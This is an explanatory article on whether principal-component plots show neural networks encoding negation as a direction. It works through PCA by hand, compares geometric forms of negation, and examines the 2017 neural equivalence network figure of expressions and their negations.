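# Negation and sign as directions in learned representations: what principal-component plots show

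## Embeddings, negation and principal components

A neural network computes with numbers, so it must first turn a word, formula or sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector that a trained network assigns to an input is called the input's embedding, though researchers usually call vectors deeper inside the network "representations". Embeddings commonly have dozens or thousands of coordinates, so researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to project them onto two axes and draw the result as a scatterplot.

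Suppose a principal-component plot shows the expressions a, b and c as black dots on the left and their negations, −a, −b and −c, as red dots on the right, with a line from each expression to its negation. *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions* (Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues, 2017) includes a plot in this style and claims only that the expressions and their negations are "discriminated" in the space. The stronger claim that the network has learned negation may also be true, but it combines several claims, and separating them requires some definitions.

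### From an expression to a vector

Allamanis and colleagues built a network that computes a formula's embedding by following its syntax tree from the leaves up. For ¬a ("not a"), the network looks up a stored vector for a and passes it through a block of arithmetic specific to the symbol ¬. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the original vector and this result each by its own matrix, adds the two products, and rescales the sum to length 1. For ¬a ∧ b ("not a, and b"), the network then passes the vectors for ¬a and b together through the block for ∧. The output at the top of the tree is the embedding of the whole formula. Training adjusts the stored vectors and the matrices until equivalent formulas get nearly the same vector.

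This arithmetic does not determine in advance where the embedding of ¬a will lie relative to that of a. Similarly, for a polynomial a, the embedding of −a need not be the embedding of a with its signs reversed, because the minus sign is an input symbol whose effect the network has to learn from its training data.

A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer using the surrounding tokens. To get one vector for the whole sentence, a researcher has to choose a layer and a method, such as taking the last token's vector or averaging the vectors of all the tokens.

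### What a direction is

A direction in a vector space is a vector of length 1. A point's position along a direction, called its projection, is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the point (2, 1) has position 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the point (1, −2) has position 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1, which is one unit from the origin in the direction opposite to u.

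Projection onto u discards the component of a vector perpendicular to u. The points (2, 1) and (−2, 4) are five units apart, but both have a projection of 2.

The claim that a network encodes negation as a direction can mean that projecting expressions' vectors onto some direction u distinguishes negated expressions from plain ones. It can also have the much stronger meaning that moving an expression's vector along u turns it into the vector of the negation.

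### Negation, negatives, polarity and opposites

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes negation in propositional logic as an operator that switches a statement between true and false and can be applied again to its own output. The arithmetical negative takes a to −a, the quantity that gives zero when added to a. The two operations behave alike in most respects, but zero is its own negative, while no statement of classical logic is equivalent to its own negation.

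Polarity is the grammatical distinction between affirmative and negated statements, and it varies independently of truth. "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" is negative and true, while "Paris is the capital of Spain" is affirmative and false. Polarity also depends on wording in ways that can be hard to specify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Gottlob Frege listed sentences such as "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever" and "Christ is mortal", and asked which of these thoughts is affirmative and which negative.

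Frege's question is hardest to answer for formulas, because every formula a is equivalent to ¬(¬a), the negation of another formula. A network that gave equivalent formulas identical vectors could still represent which formulas negate each other, but only the notation would determine which member of a pair is "the negated one". The black and red in the plot reflect how the experimenter wrote the expressions.

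Opposites such as hot and cold are contraries, which means that nothing can be both but something can be neither, as lukewarm water is. By contrast, exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. A statement can also have several contraries that differ in meaning, while all its negations are logically equivalent. For example, "No cat detests every dog" and "There is no dog that every cat detests" are both contraries of "Every cat detests every dog", but they mean different things. So even a perfectly regular step from "hot" to "cold" in a network's space would not be a step from a statement to its negation.

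For logical negation, a faithful encoding has to respect at least two facts. Writing E(A) for the embedding of A:

- E(¬A) differs from E(A);
- E(¬¬A) equals E(A), because double negation returns the original.

An encoding of negation should put a and ¬a in different places, and ¬¬a in the same place as a. The same holds for negative numbers, except that zero is its own negative. Allamanis and colleagues state the double-negation requirement as a design goal for their network. Meeting both conditions is necessary but not sufficient, because an encoding could meet them and still put ¬a where b belongs and ¬b where a belongs.

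The double-negation condition is only sometimes fair for sentences. A person who is "not unhappy" need not be happy, so a language model that represented the two phrases differently would be representing English correctly. Similarly, in intuitionistic logic A implies ¬¬A, but ¬¬A does not generally imply A.

### Principal component analysis by hand

PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive it as a maximisation problem. The first direction is the one along which the projected points have the largest variance, and each later direction has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The calculation has four steps, which can be shown with four points in the plane: (5, 4), (4, 5), (2, 1) and (1, 2).

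Centre the points. Their mean is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the average square of each coordinate, here (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5 for both, and the off-diagonal entries hold the average product of the two coordinates, (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. The matrix has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) also divides by the number of points n, but notes that in practice people divide by n − 1. That would multiply every entry here by 4/3 without changing the principal directions.

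An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5. Scaled to length 1, the eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its eigenvector. The variance is larger along (0.71, 0.71), so that is the first principal component, PC1, and (0.71, −0.71) is PC2.

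Project. The dot product of each centred point with PC1 and PC2 gives its coordinates in the plot.

| Point | Centred | Along PC1 | Along PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (4, 5) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |

Here PCA only rotated the axes, because the input had two dimensions and the output kept both. With a 64-dimensional embedding, the same steps would produce up to 64 components, and the plot would show two of them.

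### Explained variance

The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example, PC1 accounts for 4.5/5, or 90%, and PC2 for the other 10%. Jolliffe and Cadima call this share the standard measure of a component's quality. They mention a common, though subjective, rule of keeping enough components to explain 70% of the total variance.

Having few points inflates the share of variance explained by the first two principal components. After centring, n points can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, however many coordinates they have. Six expressions therefore give at most five components, so the first two must account for at least 40% of the variance, however unrelated the six vectors are.

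A high share of variance is also weak evidence of what the spread consists of. PCA assumes that large variance marks important structure, which Shlens calls a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate PCA with nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, where two components hold over 95% of the variance, and they link a compact cluster in the plot to a single species. Marchetti (2026) re-examined the same teeth in *Beyond Explained Variance* and argued that they form a ring with no clusters. This argument is not conclusive, because it depends on measuring distance by the angle between vectors, and Marchetti's alternative plot shows no ring with ordinary straight-line distance. Still, the example shows that two analysts can agree that the components hold about 95% of the variance and disagree about the shape of the data.

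### No labels and no left or right

PCA is a form of unsupervised learning, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) defines as learning from inputs without labels. In the worked example, PCA received no labels showing which points were negated. The colours are added afterwards, and the same four points support different interpretations depending on how they are labelled.

The points (5, 4), (4, 5), (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same eigenvectors and percentages of variance however they are labelled, with PC1 explaining 90%. If they are labelled a, b, −a and −b in that order, PC1 separates plain from negated, and the lines joining each item to its negation are parallel. If the labels −a and −b are then swapped, PC1 still separates plain from negated, but the lines cross in the middle. If the points are instead labelled a, −a, b and −b, PC1 separates the a's from the b's, and PC2 separates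 plain from negated.

The sign of each component is also arbitrary. If (0.71, 0.71) is an eigenvector, so is (−0.71, −0.71), with the same eigenvalue, and which one appears depends on the software. Jolliffe and Cadima warn under their plot that the coordinates on either axis may switch signs in a different program. The side on which the negated expressions appear therefore has no meaning, whether it changes between runs or stays the same. A reader can only check whether the two groups lie on opposite sides of the same plot.

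### Probes and interventions

Besides inspecting plots, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, on representations labelled, for instance, "negated" or "plain". The probe is often just a weighted sum of coordinates with a cut-off. If it does well on examples it was not trained on, the property can be read from the vectors, though the network itself may not use it.

An intervention is a change a researcher makes to a representation while the network is running. If the output changes as the researcher predicted, the network's computation depends on whatever the intervention altered.

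In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei. They then set all but the first few principal components of the internal vectors to zero and ran the rest of the network. The networks kept most of their accuracy with relatively few components. The leading components therefore held most of what those networks needed for prediction, though this does not establish what any single component represents.

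### Four claims

"The network has learned negation" can mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. The network's vectors separate negated from plain expressions: some boundary has the one group on one side and the other group on the other. This is cheap in a space of many dimensions. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary almost always exists for any division into two groups, including a random one.

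2. They are separated in the same way every time. A single rule takes each expression's vector to the vector of its negation, and it also works for expressions that played no part in finding the rule. In the four-point example with parallel lines, the rule is to add (−3, −3).

3. The separation carries the meaning of negation, as opposed to something that tends to come with it, such as an extra symbol or a longer formula. Double negations make a good test, since ¬¬a should land on a. So do formulas like ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b), which contains three negation signs and is equivalent to a ∧ b.

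4. The network uses the separation. Later stages of the computation depend on it, so that if a researcher moves the vector for a to where the rule puts its negation, the network goes on to give the output that fits the negation. A scatterplot cannot show this, because it records where the vectors lie and leaves out everything the network does with them afterwards.

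## The geometric forms negation can take

If one rule maps every expression's vector to the vector of its negation, it could take any of the five geometric forms below. In these, x is an expression's vector, u is a direction, x·u is the position of x along u, d is a fixed vector, c is a fixed point and N is a matrix.

| Form | Vector of the negation | Vector after a second negation |
|---|---|---|
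| Translation | x + d | x + 2d |
| Reflection of one coordinate | x − 2(x·u)u | x |
| Point reflection | 2c − x | x |
| Projection | x − (x·u)u | x − (x·u)u |
| Linear map | Nx | N²x |

A form can represent classical negation only if applying it twice gives back x (last column). Both reflections meet this condition, but translation and projection do not. A linear map N meets it only if N² is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged.

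### Translation

The phrase "negation direction" most naturally suggests a translation, which moves every expression the same distance in the same direction. A model that represents a phrase as the sum of its words' vectors negates this way, because it adds the vector d of "not" to the vector of the rest of the phrase. If a lies at x, "not not a" lies at x + 2d. Double negation therefore returns to x only if d = 0, which would also put a and ¬a in the same place.

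Even if negation adds the same vector d to every expression, plain and negated expressions may not separate along d. Suppose d has length 3 and two plain expressions have positions 0 and 10 along its direction. Their negations have positions 3 and 13, so no cut-off on this axis puts the plain expressions on one side and the negated ones on the other. This happens because the plain expressions differ from each other by more than the length of d.

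Some networks also rescale their vectors to length 1, as the network of Allamanis and colleagues does after each operation. If x and x + d both have length 1, then x·u = −|d|/2, where |d| is the length of d and u is its direction. Negation can therefore be a constant offset d only for expressions that all have the same position along u. Adding d again would give x + 2d, whose squared length is 1 + 2|d|². If all of a network's embeddings have length 1, the embedding of ¬¬a must be somewhere else, perhaps back at that of a.

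### Reflection

Reflection reverses the sign of a vector's position along u and leaves the part perpendicular to u unchanged. If u = (0.6, 0.8), the vector x = (2, 1) has position 2 along u. Its reflection is (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), which has position −2. Reflecting again adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) and returns (2, 1).

Vectors with position 0 along u lie on the mirror, so reflection does not move them. This is correct for the number zero, which is its own negative, but a statement on the mirror would have the same vector as its negation.

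Reflection and translation can look identical in a plot of plain and once-negated expressions. Let u be (0, 1) and let two plain expressions lie at (1, 2) and (4, 2). Reflection takes them to (1, −2) and (4, −2), and so does adding the constant offset (0, −4). This happens whenever all the plain expressions have the same position along u. Telling the two rules apart then requires embedding the double negations ¬¬a, which reflection places back at (1, 2) and (4, 2) and translation places at (1, −6) and (4, −6).

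### Point reflection

Point reflection reverses every coordinate about a centre c, so each expression and its negation lie on opposite sides of c, at equal distances from it. If c is the origin, the negation of x is −x. Only c stays fixed, which suits signed numbers if zero lies at c, because zero is its own negation.

Point reflection is a problem for sentences because it reverses every coordinate. "The city is not in India" is still about a city and about India, but if its vector were the reflection of the one for "The city is in India", only their exact opposition would indicate the shared subject matter.

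### Projection, or orthogonal negation

Projection deletes the part of a vector that lies along u. In the example above, projecting (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), which is halfway between (2, 1) and its reflection, (−0.4, −2.2). A second projection changes nothing, because no component along u remains. No later step can recover x, because (2, 1) and its reflection both project to the same point.

Widdows (2003) proposed using projection to exclude unwanted meanings from a search in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*. *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of a user who wants documents about suits as clothing. The vector for "suit" is the sum of a lawsuit part and a garment part, and projecting it onto the space perpendicular to "lawsuit" removes most of the legal sense. *Compositional Operators in Distributional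 Semantics* (2014) gives the similar example of "rock" without "music".

Projection improves on ordinary Boolean exclusion because the query also loses its similarity to words whose vectors are close to "lawsuit", such as other legal terms. *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* reports that in experiments by Widdows and Peters, this reduced the occurrence of synonyms and neighbours of the excluded word by as much as 76% compared with Boolean methods. The operation is irreversible, but this does not matter for a search engine.

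But u here is the direction of the excluded word, so it changes with every query. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, point out that this makes orthogonal negation a relation between two terms, "A NOT B", and leaves plain "NOT B" without a meaning. Projecting any word's vector orthogonally to itself gives the zero vector, so "not blue" and "not heavy" would get the same representation.

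One way around this is to define a word's negation as the set of all vectors perpendicular to it, as *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* does. Negating twice then gives the line through the original word, because that line contains exactly the vectors perpendicular to the whole set. The law of excluded middle does not hold in its usual form, because some vectors are neither on that line nor in the negation. For example, if a word's vector is (1, 0), the line is the horizontal axis and the negation is the vertical axis, so the point (3, 4) is on neither.

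In *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, Lewis (2020) objects to representing a word as a vector but its negation as a space, since this makes them different kinds of object. She represents both as matrices instead. For a word with a single unit vector w, the matrix W projects onto w. For a broader word such as "mammal", W combines the matrices of its instances (dogs, cats, whales), scaled so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1. The matrix for "not w" is I − W, where I is the identity matrix.

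Negation maps a matrix W to I − W, which is a point reflection with centre I/2 in the space of matrices. Negating twice therefore returns the original matrix, since I − (I − W) = W. The operation began as a projection, which failed this double-negation test, but it passes when the objects are matrices.

Lewis's operator also reverses entailment, as negation should. She orders the matrices so that "dog" can fall under "mammal", and subtracting both from I puts "not mammal" under "not dog". This is a stricter requirement than double negation. Her small test used sentence pairs such as "some non-mammals run" and "some non-dogs move", where the first entails the second, and scored the model by the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). With the entailment measure that worked best, multiplying the noun and verb matrices entry by entry scored 0.960 without negation and 0.950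 with both words negated. With only the noun negated, it scored 0.874, which is worse than the 0.921 from ignoring the verb. The operator's algebraic properties therefore did not carry over fully to composed sentences, and Lewis has no explanation for this weakness.

### Linear maps

Multiplying by a matrix N can produce a projection, a reflection or a point reflection about the origin, but it can also produce many transformations that could not represent negation. A quarter turn, for example, takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and then to (−2, −1), and returns to (2, 1) only after four applications.

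*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) represents negation as a matrix that swaps two coordinates, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Applying it twice restores the original. In the paper's simplest example, one coordinate stands for "true" and the other for "false", so "John does not like Mary" gets the opposite truth value to "John likes Mary". The model also allows degrees. If "likes" is ¾ "loves" and ¼ "hates", then "does not like" is ¼ "loves" and ¾ "hates".

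The swap is a reflection with u = (0.71, −0.71), and it leaves vectors with equal coordinates unchanged. A vector and its reflection need not be opposite or even perpendicular. For example, the dot product of "likes" and "does not like" is 3/8, which Coecke and colleagues admit might seem unintuitive. They chose the swap matrix by hand, so it shows how negation could work but is not evidence that a trained network would learn it.

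The requirement N² = I has a simple geometric consequence. Any vector can be split as

x = ½(x + Nx) + ½(x − Nx).

If double negation restores every vector, so that N² = I for a linear map N, then N keeps one part of each vector x, ½(x + Nx), and reverses the rest, ½(x − Nx). The two parts need not be perpendicular, and the reversed parts can span one dimension or many. To test a trained network, a researcher can fit the matrix N that best maps unnegated vectors to their negated counterparts and check how close N² is to I.

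### "Not blue" is still a colour

Hermann and colleagues argue that "not blue" should stay close to other colours while differing from "blue". They divide the vector for a word such as "blue" into a domain part, which records that the word is about colour, and a value part, which records which colour it is. In their account, negation keeps the domain part and inverts some or all of the value part.

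They also want negation to weaken the value, because "not bad" is less positive than "good", even though "good" and "bad" are antonyms. So they multiply the inverted coordinates by a number μ between 0 and 1, using a diagonal matrix J_μ with entries of 1 for the coordinates it keeps and −μ for those it inverts.

For example, let μ be 0.5, and give "good" and "bad" the same domain coordinate, 3, and the values 4 and −4. Then:

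- "not bad" is (3, 2), positive but weaker than "good";
- "not not bad" is (3, −1), negative but much weaker than "bad";
- "not not good" is (3, 1).

Inverting twice multiplies the value by μ², so when μ ≠ 1 the vector does not return to its starting point. The paper's title indicates that this is deliberate. It suits ordinary English but would be a mistake for logical formulas, where two negations must cancel. When μ = 1, J_μ is an ordinary reflection of several coordinates, and two inversions do cancel.

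Hermann and colleagues then argue that a family of additive models cannot implement this kind of negation. In these models each word has a vector v, for its content, and a matrix M, for its effect on the words it combines with. To combine a and b, the model applies each word's matrix to the other's vector and adds the results, and it also adds the matrices:

vector of the phrase = M_a v_b + M_b v_a

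matrix of the phrase = M_a + M_b

For "not a" to have the vector J_μ v_a whatever a is, "not" must have a zero vector and the matrix J_μ. But "not blue" should affect a following noun the same way "blue" does, so the matrix of "not a" must be M_a. Since the model computes that matrix as M_not + M_a, the matrix of "not" would have to be zero, which contradicts the requirement that it be J_μ.

Hermann and colleagues describe this as a failure of double negation, though the contradiction already arises with one "not". If "not" keeps the matrix J_μ, the content vector of "not not a" is J_μ²v_a, as they want. The problem is in the phrase's matrix, M_a + 2J_μ, because each "not" adds a J_μ that acts on the word after the phrase. In "not blue car", this partly negates "car" as well as "blue".

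To fix this, they propose giving each word a number that controls how much of its matrix passes up to the phrase, and setting this number to zero for "not". They report no experiments. They also leave out the nonlinear functions that such models normally apply, arguing without proof that a simple one would not be powerful enough to help. The argument is therefore good against models that combine all words by the same sum, but it has little force against a network like that of Allamanis and colleagues, which has separate arithmetic for ¬ and passes only a vector upwards.

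### What principal components do to pairs

PCA does not use the labels, so a plot of principal components shows these forms only indirectly, but we can calculate what the plot will show.

Let x be an expression's vector and y the vector of its negation. Their midpoint is m = (x + y)/2 and their half-difference is h = (y − x)/2, so x = m − h and y = m + h. If negation is a matrix N with N² = I and y = Nx, then it leaves m unchanged and reverses the sign of h.

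The mean of all the vectors is the mean of the midpoints, because −h and +h cancel within each pair. Let q be a midpoint after subtracting this mean. The centred vectors of the pair are q − h and q + h. The covariance matrix is the average of each centred vector multiplied by its own transpose, where vvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of v's i-th and j-th coordinates. For one pair,

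(q − h)(q − h)ᵀ = qqᵀ − qhᵀ − hqᵀ + hhᵀ

(q + h)(q + h)ᵀ = qqᵀ + qhᵀ + hqᵀ + hhᵀ

and the average of the two is qqᵀ + hhᵀ. Averaging over all pairs gives

pooled covariance = covariance of the midpoints + average of hhᵀ.

This holds for any set of pairs, whatever the rule that connects them.

If negation is a translation by d, h is d/2 for every pair, so the second term is ddᵀ/4. This term adds a variance of |d|²/4 along d and none in perpendicular directions. The lines from expressions to their negations are parallel and equally long, and they remain so in any two-component plot, although they may shrink to points.

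Under reflection, the midpoints lie on the mirror and the lines are all parallel to u, but their lengths vary with the expressions' distances from the mirror. Unequal lengths are a sign of reflection, or of some other rule that depends on x, if the differences are too large to be noise. If plain expressions lie on both sides of the mirror, some lines run from left to right and others from right to left. Under projection, the lines are also parallel to u, and the negated expressions all have the same position along u, so they fall on a straight line in a plot with u as an axis.

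Under point reflection, the midpoint between each expression x and its negation is the centre c. The covariance of the midpoints is therefore zero, and all the spread comes from hhᵀ, where h = c − x. The principal components are then the directions in which the expressions differ from the centre, which are directions of content. The lines joining expressions to their negations all cross at the centre, but each has its own direction, so there is no single negation direction.

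The four points used earlier, (5, 4), (4, 5), (2, 1) and (1, 2), can illustrate both translation and point reflection, depending on their labels. If they are a, b, −a and −b in that order, negation is a translation by d = (−3, −3), and ddᵀ/4 has 2.25 in every entry. The midpoints (3.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 3.5) have a covariance matrix with rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), so the sum has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5), as before. Swapping the labels −a and −b makes negation a point reflection through (3, 3). Both midpoints are then (3, 3), so their covariance is zero, and the average of hhᵀ alone gives the same total.

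In the point-reflected version, PC1 separates plain from negated only because a and b happen to lie on the same side of the centre. A third expression at (2, 3) would lie on the side of −a and −b, and its negation, at (4, 3), on the side of a and b. When a plot shows few expressions, a reader should look at the lines as well as the colours.

### When a consistent offset disappears

Suppose the midpoints have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along a second, and negation adds a constant offset d along a third axis, where the midpoints do not vary. The offset contributes a variance of |d|²/4 along that third axis, so its length alone determines which principal component it appears in.

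| Length of offset | Variance along offset | Share of total variance | Component | Variance shown by PC1 and PC2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 56% | PC1 | 91% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 31% | PC2 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 10% | PC3 | 90% |

With an offset of length 5, plain expressions appear on one side of the plot and negated ones on the other, with long parallel lines between them. At length 3, the separation moves to the second axis. At length 1.5, it disappears from the plot, and each expression falls exactly on top of its negation.

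The rule is equally consistent in all three cases, and a probe could separate the two groups perfectly. Here, the offset is PC1 if it is longer than 4 and visible in the plot if it is longer than 2. The plot in which negation is not visible accounts for 90% of the variance, more than the plot in which negation is PC2. So the rank of a negation direction measures the size of the negation offset relative to the variation among the expressions, and that variation depends on which expressions the researcher chose. Adding more diverse expressions could move the offset from PC1 to PC3 without any change to the network.

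### Numbers on a circle

A network may represent numbers so that negation changes the sign of half the coordinates. In arithmetic modulo p, numbers wrap around after p, as hours do on a clock. A network can place each number a on a circle at the angle θ = 2πka/p, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle, and a network can use several circles with different frequencies.

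Replacing a by −a replaces θ by −θ. Since cos(−θ) = cos θ and sin(−θ) = −sin θ, this reflects the points in each plane across the cosine axis. On a clock with p = 12 and k = 1, the number 1 lies at (0.87, 0.5) and −1, equivalent to 11, lies at (0.87, −0.5). With k = 2, they lie at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87).

This encoding handles double negation correctly, and negation correctly leaves only 0 and 6 unchanged, since −6 and 6 are the same hour. But it has no boundary between plain and negative numbers, since 11 is as much a plain number as 1 is. In a plot of one circle, the lines from a to −a are parallel but differ in length, and some point in the opposite direction from others. The cosines and sines have the same variance, 0.5, so PCA does not favor any pair of axes in the plane, and the mirror line can appear at any angle.

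Some trained networks use circular encodings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, who found that a network trained on modular addition mapped its inputs onto a circle and computed its answers by combining rotations. It also cites Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that general language models represent numbers on a helix when adding. A helix combines a circle with steady movement along an axis. If a model extended the helix to negative numbers, negating a number would flip the signs of its sine coordinate and its position along the axis, but leave its cosine coordinate unchanged.

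Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for wave-like patterns in the input embeddings of open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe built from sines and cosines to identify the integers from 0 to 999, and tested it on numbers it had not seen in training. It identified these nearly perfectly for most of the models, whose number embeddings also form waves in principal-component plots. Štefánik and colleagues also found the pattern in the models' later layers, where similar probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases.

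Some evidence suggests that the pattern matters for arithmetic. The probe misread four number tokens in a small Llama 3 model. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these tokens to fit the waves, errors on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, though they describe the scale of this experiment as anecdotal. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model barely shows the waves yet gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so they are not necessary for good arithmetic.

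However, these language-model studies cover only tokens for non-negative integers. The probes predict integers from 0 to 999, and the subtraction problems of Kadlčík and colleagues always take a smaller number from a larger one, so no answer is negative. If a model puts −7 on the same circles as 7, the mirror image follows from the geometry. But a model could instead leave the number's embedding unchanged and represent the minus sign in a separate direction, and negation would then look like a translation.

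## The 2017 plot of expressions and their negations

The black and red plot comes from work on neural equivalence networks, which Allamanis and colleagues presented at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. The plot is an early, explicit example of reading negation from principal components, though negation was not their main subject. They wanted a network that gives equivalent expressions the same vector even when the expressions look very different. For example, a − ((a + a) + c) and (b − b) − (a + c) should share a vector because both equal −a − c. The network also has to give different vectors to expressions that look similar but are not equivalent, such as a + c·(a + c) and b + c·(a + c).

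### How the network computes a vector

The network works up the syntax tree with a separate block of arithmetic for each operator. Previous tree networks used a single layer per operator. Allamanis and colleagues found this too weak even for exclusive or (⊕), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They added a second layer and a linear path that carries the inputs around the nonlinear function.

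In a deep tree, the same block runs repeatedly on its own output and amplifies its errors. The network therefore rescales every vector, including the stored vectors of the variables, to length 1. Allamanis and colleagues call this step vital because all their multi-layer tree networks trained poorly without it.

Even then, the network could keep several locations for a single meaning. To discourage this, they added a subexpression autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. At each operator in the tree:

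- It takes the vectors of the operator's inputs and of its result, and sets some of the entries to zero at random.
- It compresses what remains into 8 numbers and reconstructs the input vectors from them.
- The operator's own block recomputes the result from the reconstructed inputs.
- Training rewards reconstructed inputs and results that point the same way as the originals.

If two equivalent subexpressions have different vectors, the autoencoder will often reconstruct the same vector for both, which pulls them together. It also trains the network to make a's vector predictable from the vector of ¬a. This discourages the network from representing negation as a projection, which would erase part of a. Without the autoencoder, the area under the network's score curve fell by 16.8% on classes of expressions from training and by 19.7% on new classes.

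### What training already requires

Allamanis and colleagues generated every expression up to a given size and used symbolic simplification to sort them into equivalence classes. During training, each class e has a vector q_e and a number β_e, and an expression with vector r gets the score r·q_e + β_e for that class. The classification loss is zero when the correct class outscores every other class by at least a margin m, which they set to 0.5.

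Let r be the vector of A, in class e, and s the vector of ¬A, in class f. If both classes are in the training data, zero loss on both expressions requires

r·q_e + β_e ≥ r·q_f + β_f + m

s·q_f + β_f ≥ s·q_e + β_e + m.

Adding the two inequalities gives

(r − s)·(q_e − q_f) ≥ 2m.

So r and s cannot be equal, and training pushes an expression and its negation apart. But the same inequality holds for any two expressions that are not equivalent, such as a and b. It does not require r and s to be opposite, or even far apart, because a large difference between q_e and q_f can make up for a small one between r and s.

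Training also rewards the network for handling double negation. A and ¬¬A belong to the same class, so both vectors have to score highest for that class. One of the paper's sample expressions is ¬(¬((b ∨ a) ⇒ b)), in the class of ¬a ∨ b. If the vector of ¬¬a lands near that of a, we can conclude that training succeeded, but we learn little about how the network represents negation. The plot adds the observation that the plotted pairs lie on opposite sides.

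The polynomial data contain no negation operator. The smallest polynomial dataset has three variables, the operators + and −, and expressions of up to five symbols (not counting brackets). If both operators always take two inputs, there are 3 expressions with one symbol, 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 with three symbols, and 2 × 2² × 3³ = 216 with five. The total of 237 matches the number that Allamanis and colleagues report, so none of the expressions applies a minus sign to a single input.

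The network therefore receives −a only in forms such as a − (a + a), and no block handles only negation. The closest the data comes to double negation is an identity such as a − (a − b) = b. Training on this identity rewards the network for making "subtract from a" an operation that undoes itself, and negation is the special case of subtracting from zero.

### What the nearest-neighbour score measures

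Allamanis and colleagues held back 20% of the equivalence classes from training. For each expression in these classes, they found the five nearest vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product for vectors of length 1. The score is the share of these neighbours that are equivalent to the expression, adjusted for classes with fewer than five members.

| Dataset | Operators | Variables | Expressions | Neural equivalence network | Two-layer tree network |
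|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPPOLY10 | +, − | 3 | 57,909 | 99.3% | 7.1% |
| SIMPBOOL8 | ∧, ∨, ¬ | 3 | 39,048 | 97.4% | 25.5% |
| POLY8 | +, −, · | 3 | 11,451 | 86.2% | 14.8% |
| BOOLL5 | ∧, ∨, ¬, ⊕, ⇒ | 10 | 36,050 | 75.2% | 0.5% |
| BOOL8 | ∧, ∨, ¬, ⊕, ⇒ | 3 | 257,784 | 58.1% | 15.4% |
| POLY5 | +, −, · | 3 | 516 | 55.3% | 59.1% |

The two-layer tree network lacks the linear path, the rescaling and the autoencoder. It did better only on POLY5, and Allamanis and colleagues suggest this may be because that dataset is small.

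The harder Boolean datasets add exclusive or (⊕) and implication (⇒), and most of the network's Boolean mistakes involve one of these. For example, in BOOL8 the nearest neighbour of (a ∧ a) ∧ (c ⇒ ¬c), which means "a and not c", was a formula that is always false. Every confusion that Allamanis and colleagues found among the BOOL5 errors and the 100 expressions they checked in the ten-variable BOOL10 dataset involved ⊕ or ⇒.

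The score measures whether equivalent expressions cluster together, but not how the clusters are arranged. If every expression equal to −a moved together to an empty part of the sphere, the score would stay the same. So a score of 99.3% is compatible with −a lying either opposite a or at a right angle to it.

The Boolean scores give some indirect evidence about negation. A model can score well on an unseen class whose expressions contain ¬ only if its ¬ block maps differently written versions of the same formula to nearly the same place. This suggests that the block's output depends more on what a formula means than on how it is written, at least for formulas built from ∧, ∨ and ¬.

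### Reading the figure

The figure has two panels in the black and red style, one for Boolean formulas and one for polynomials. The plain expressions in each panel are simple, and no two are equivalent.

In the preprint, Allamanis and colleagues interpret the polynomial panel as separating polynomials with a from those with −a along the left-right direction, b from −b along the top-bottom direction, and c from −c along the diagonal y = x. The conference version has "1 and −a" for the first pair, almost certainly a misprint for "a and −a". The preprint also described the negations as "easily discriminated" and the pattern as "very clear", but the conference version dropped "easily" and "very".

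On this reading, each variable has its own direction, and negation reverses all of them, much like a point reflection. This reading is incompatible with a single negation direction shared by all expressions.

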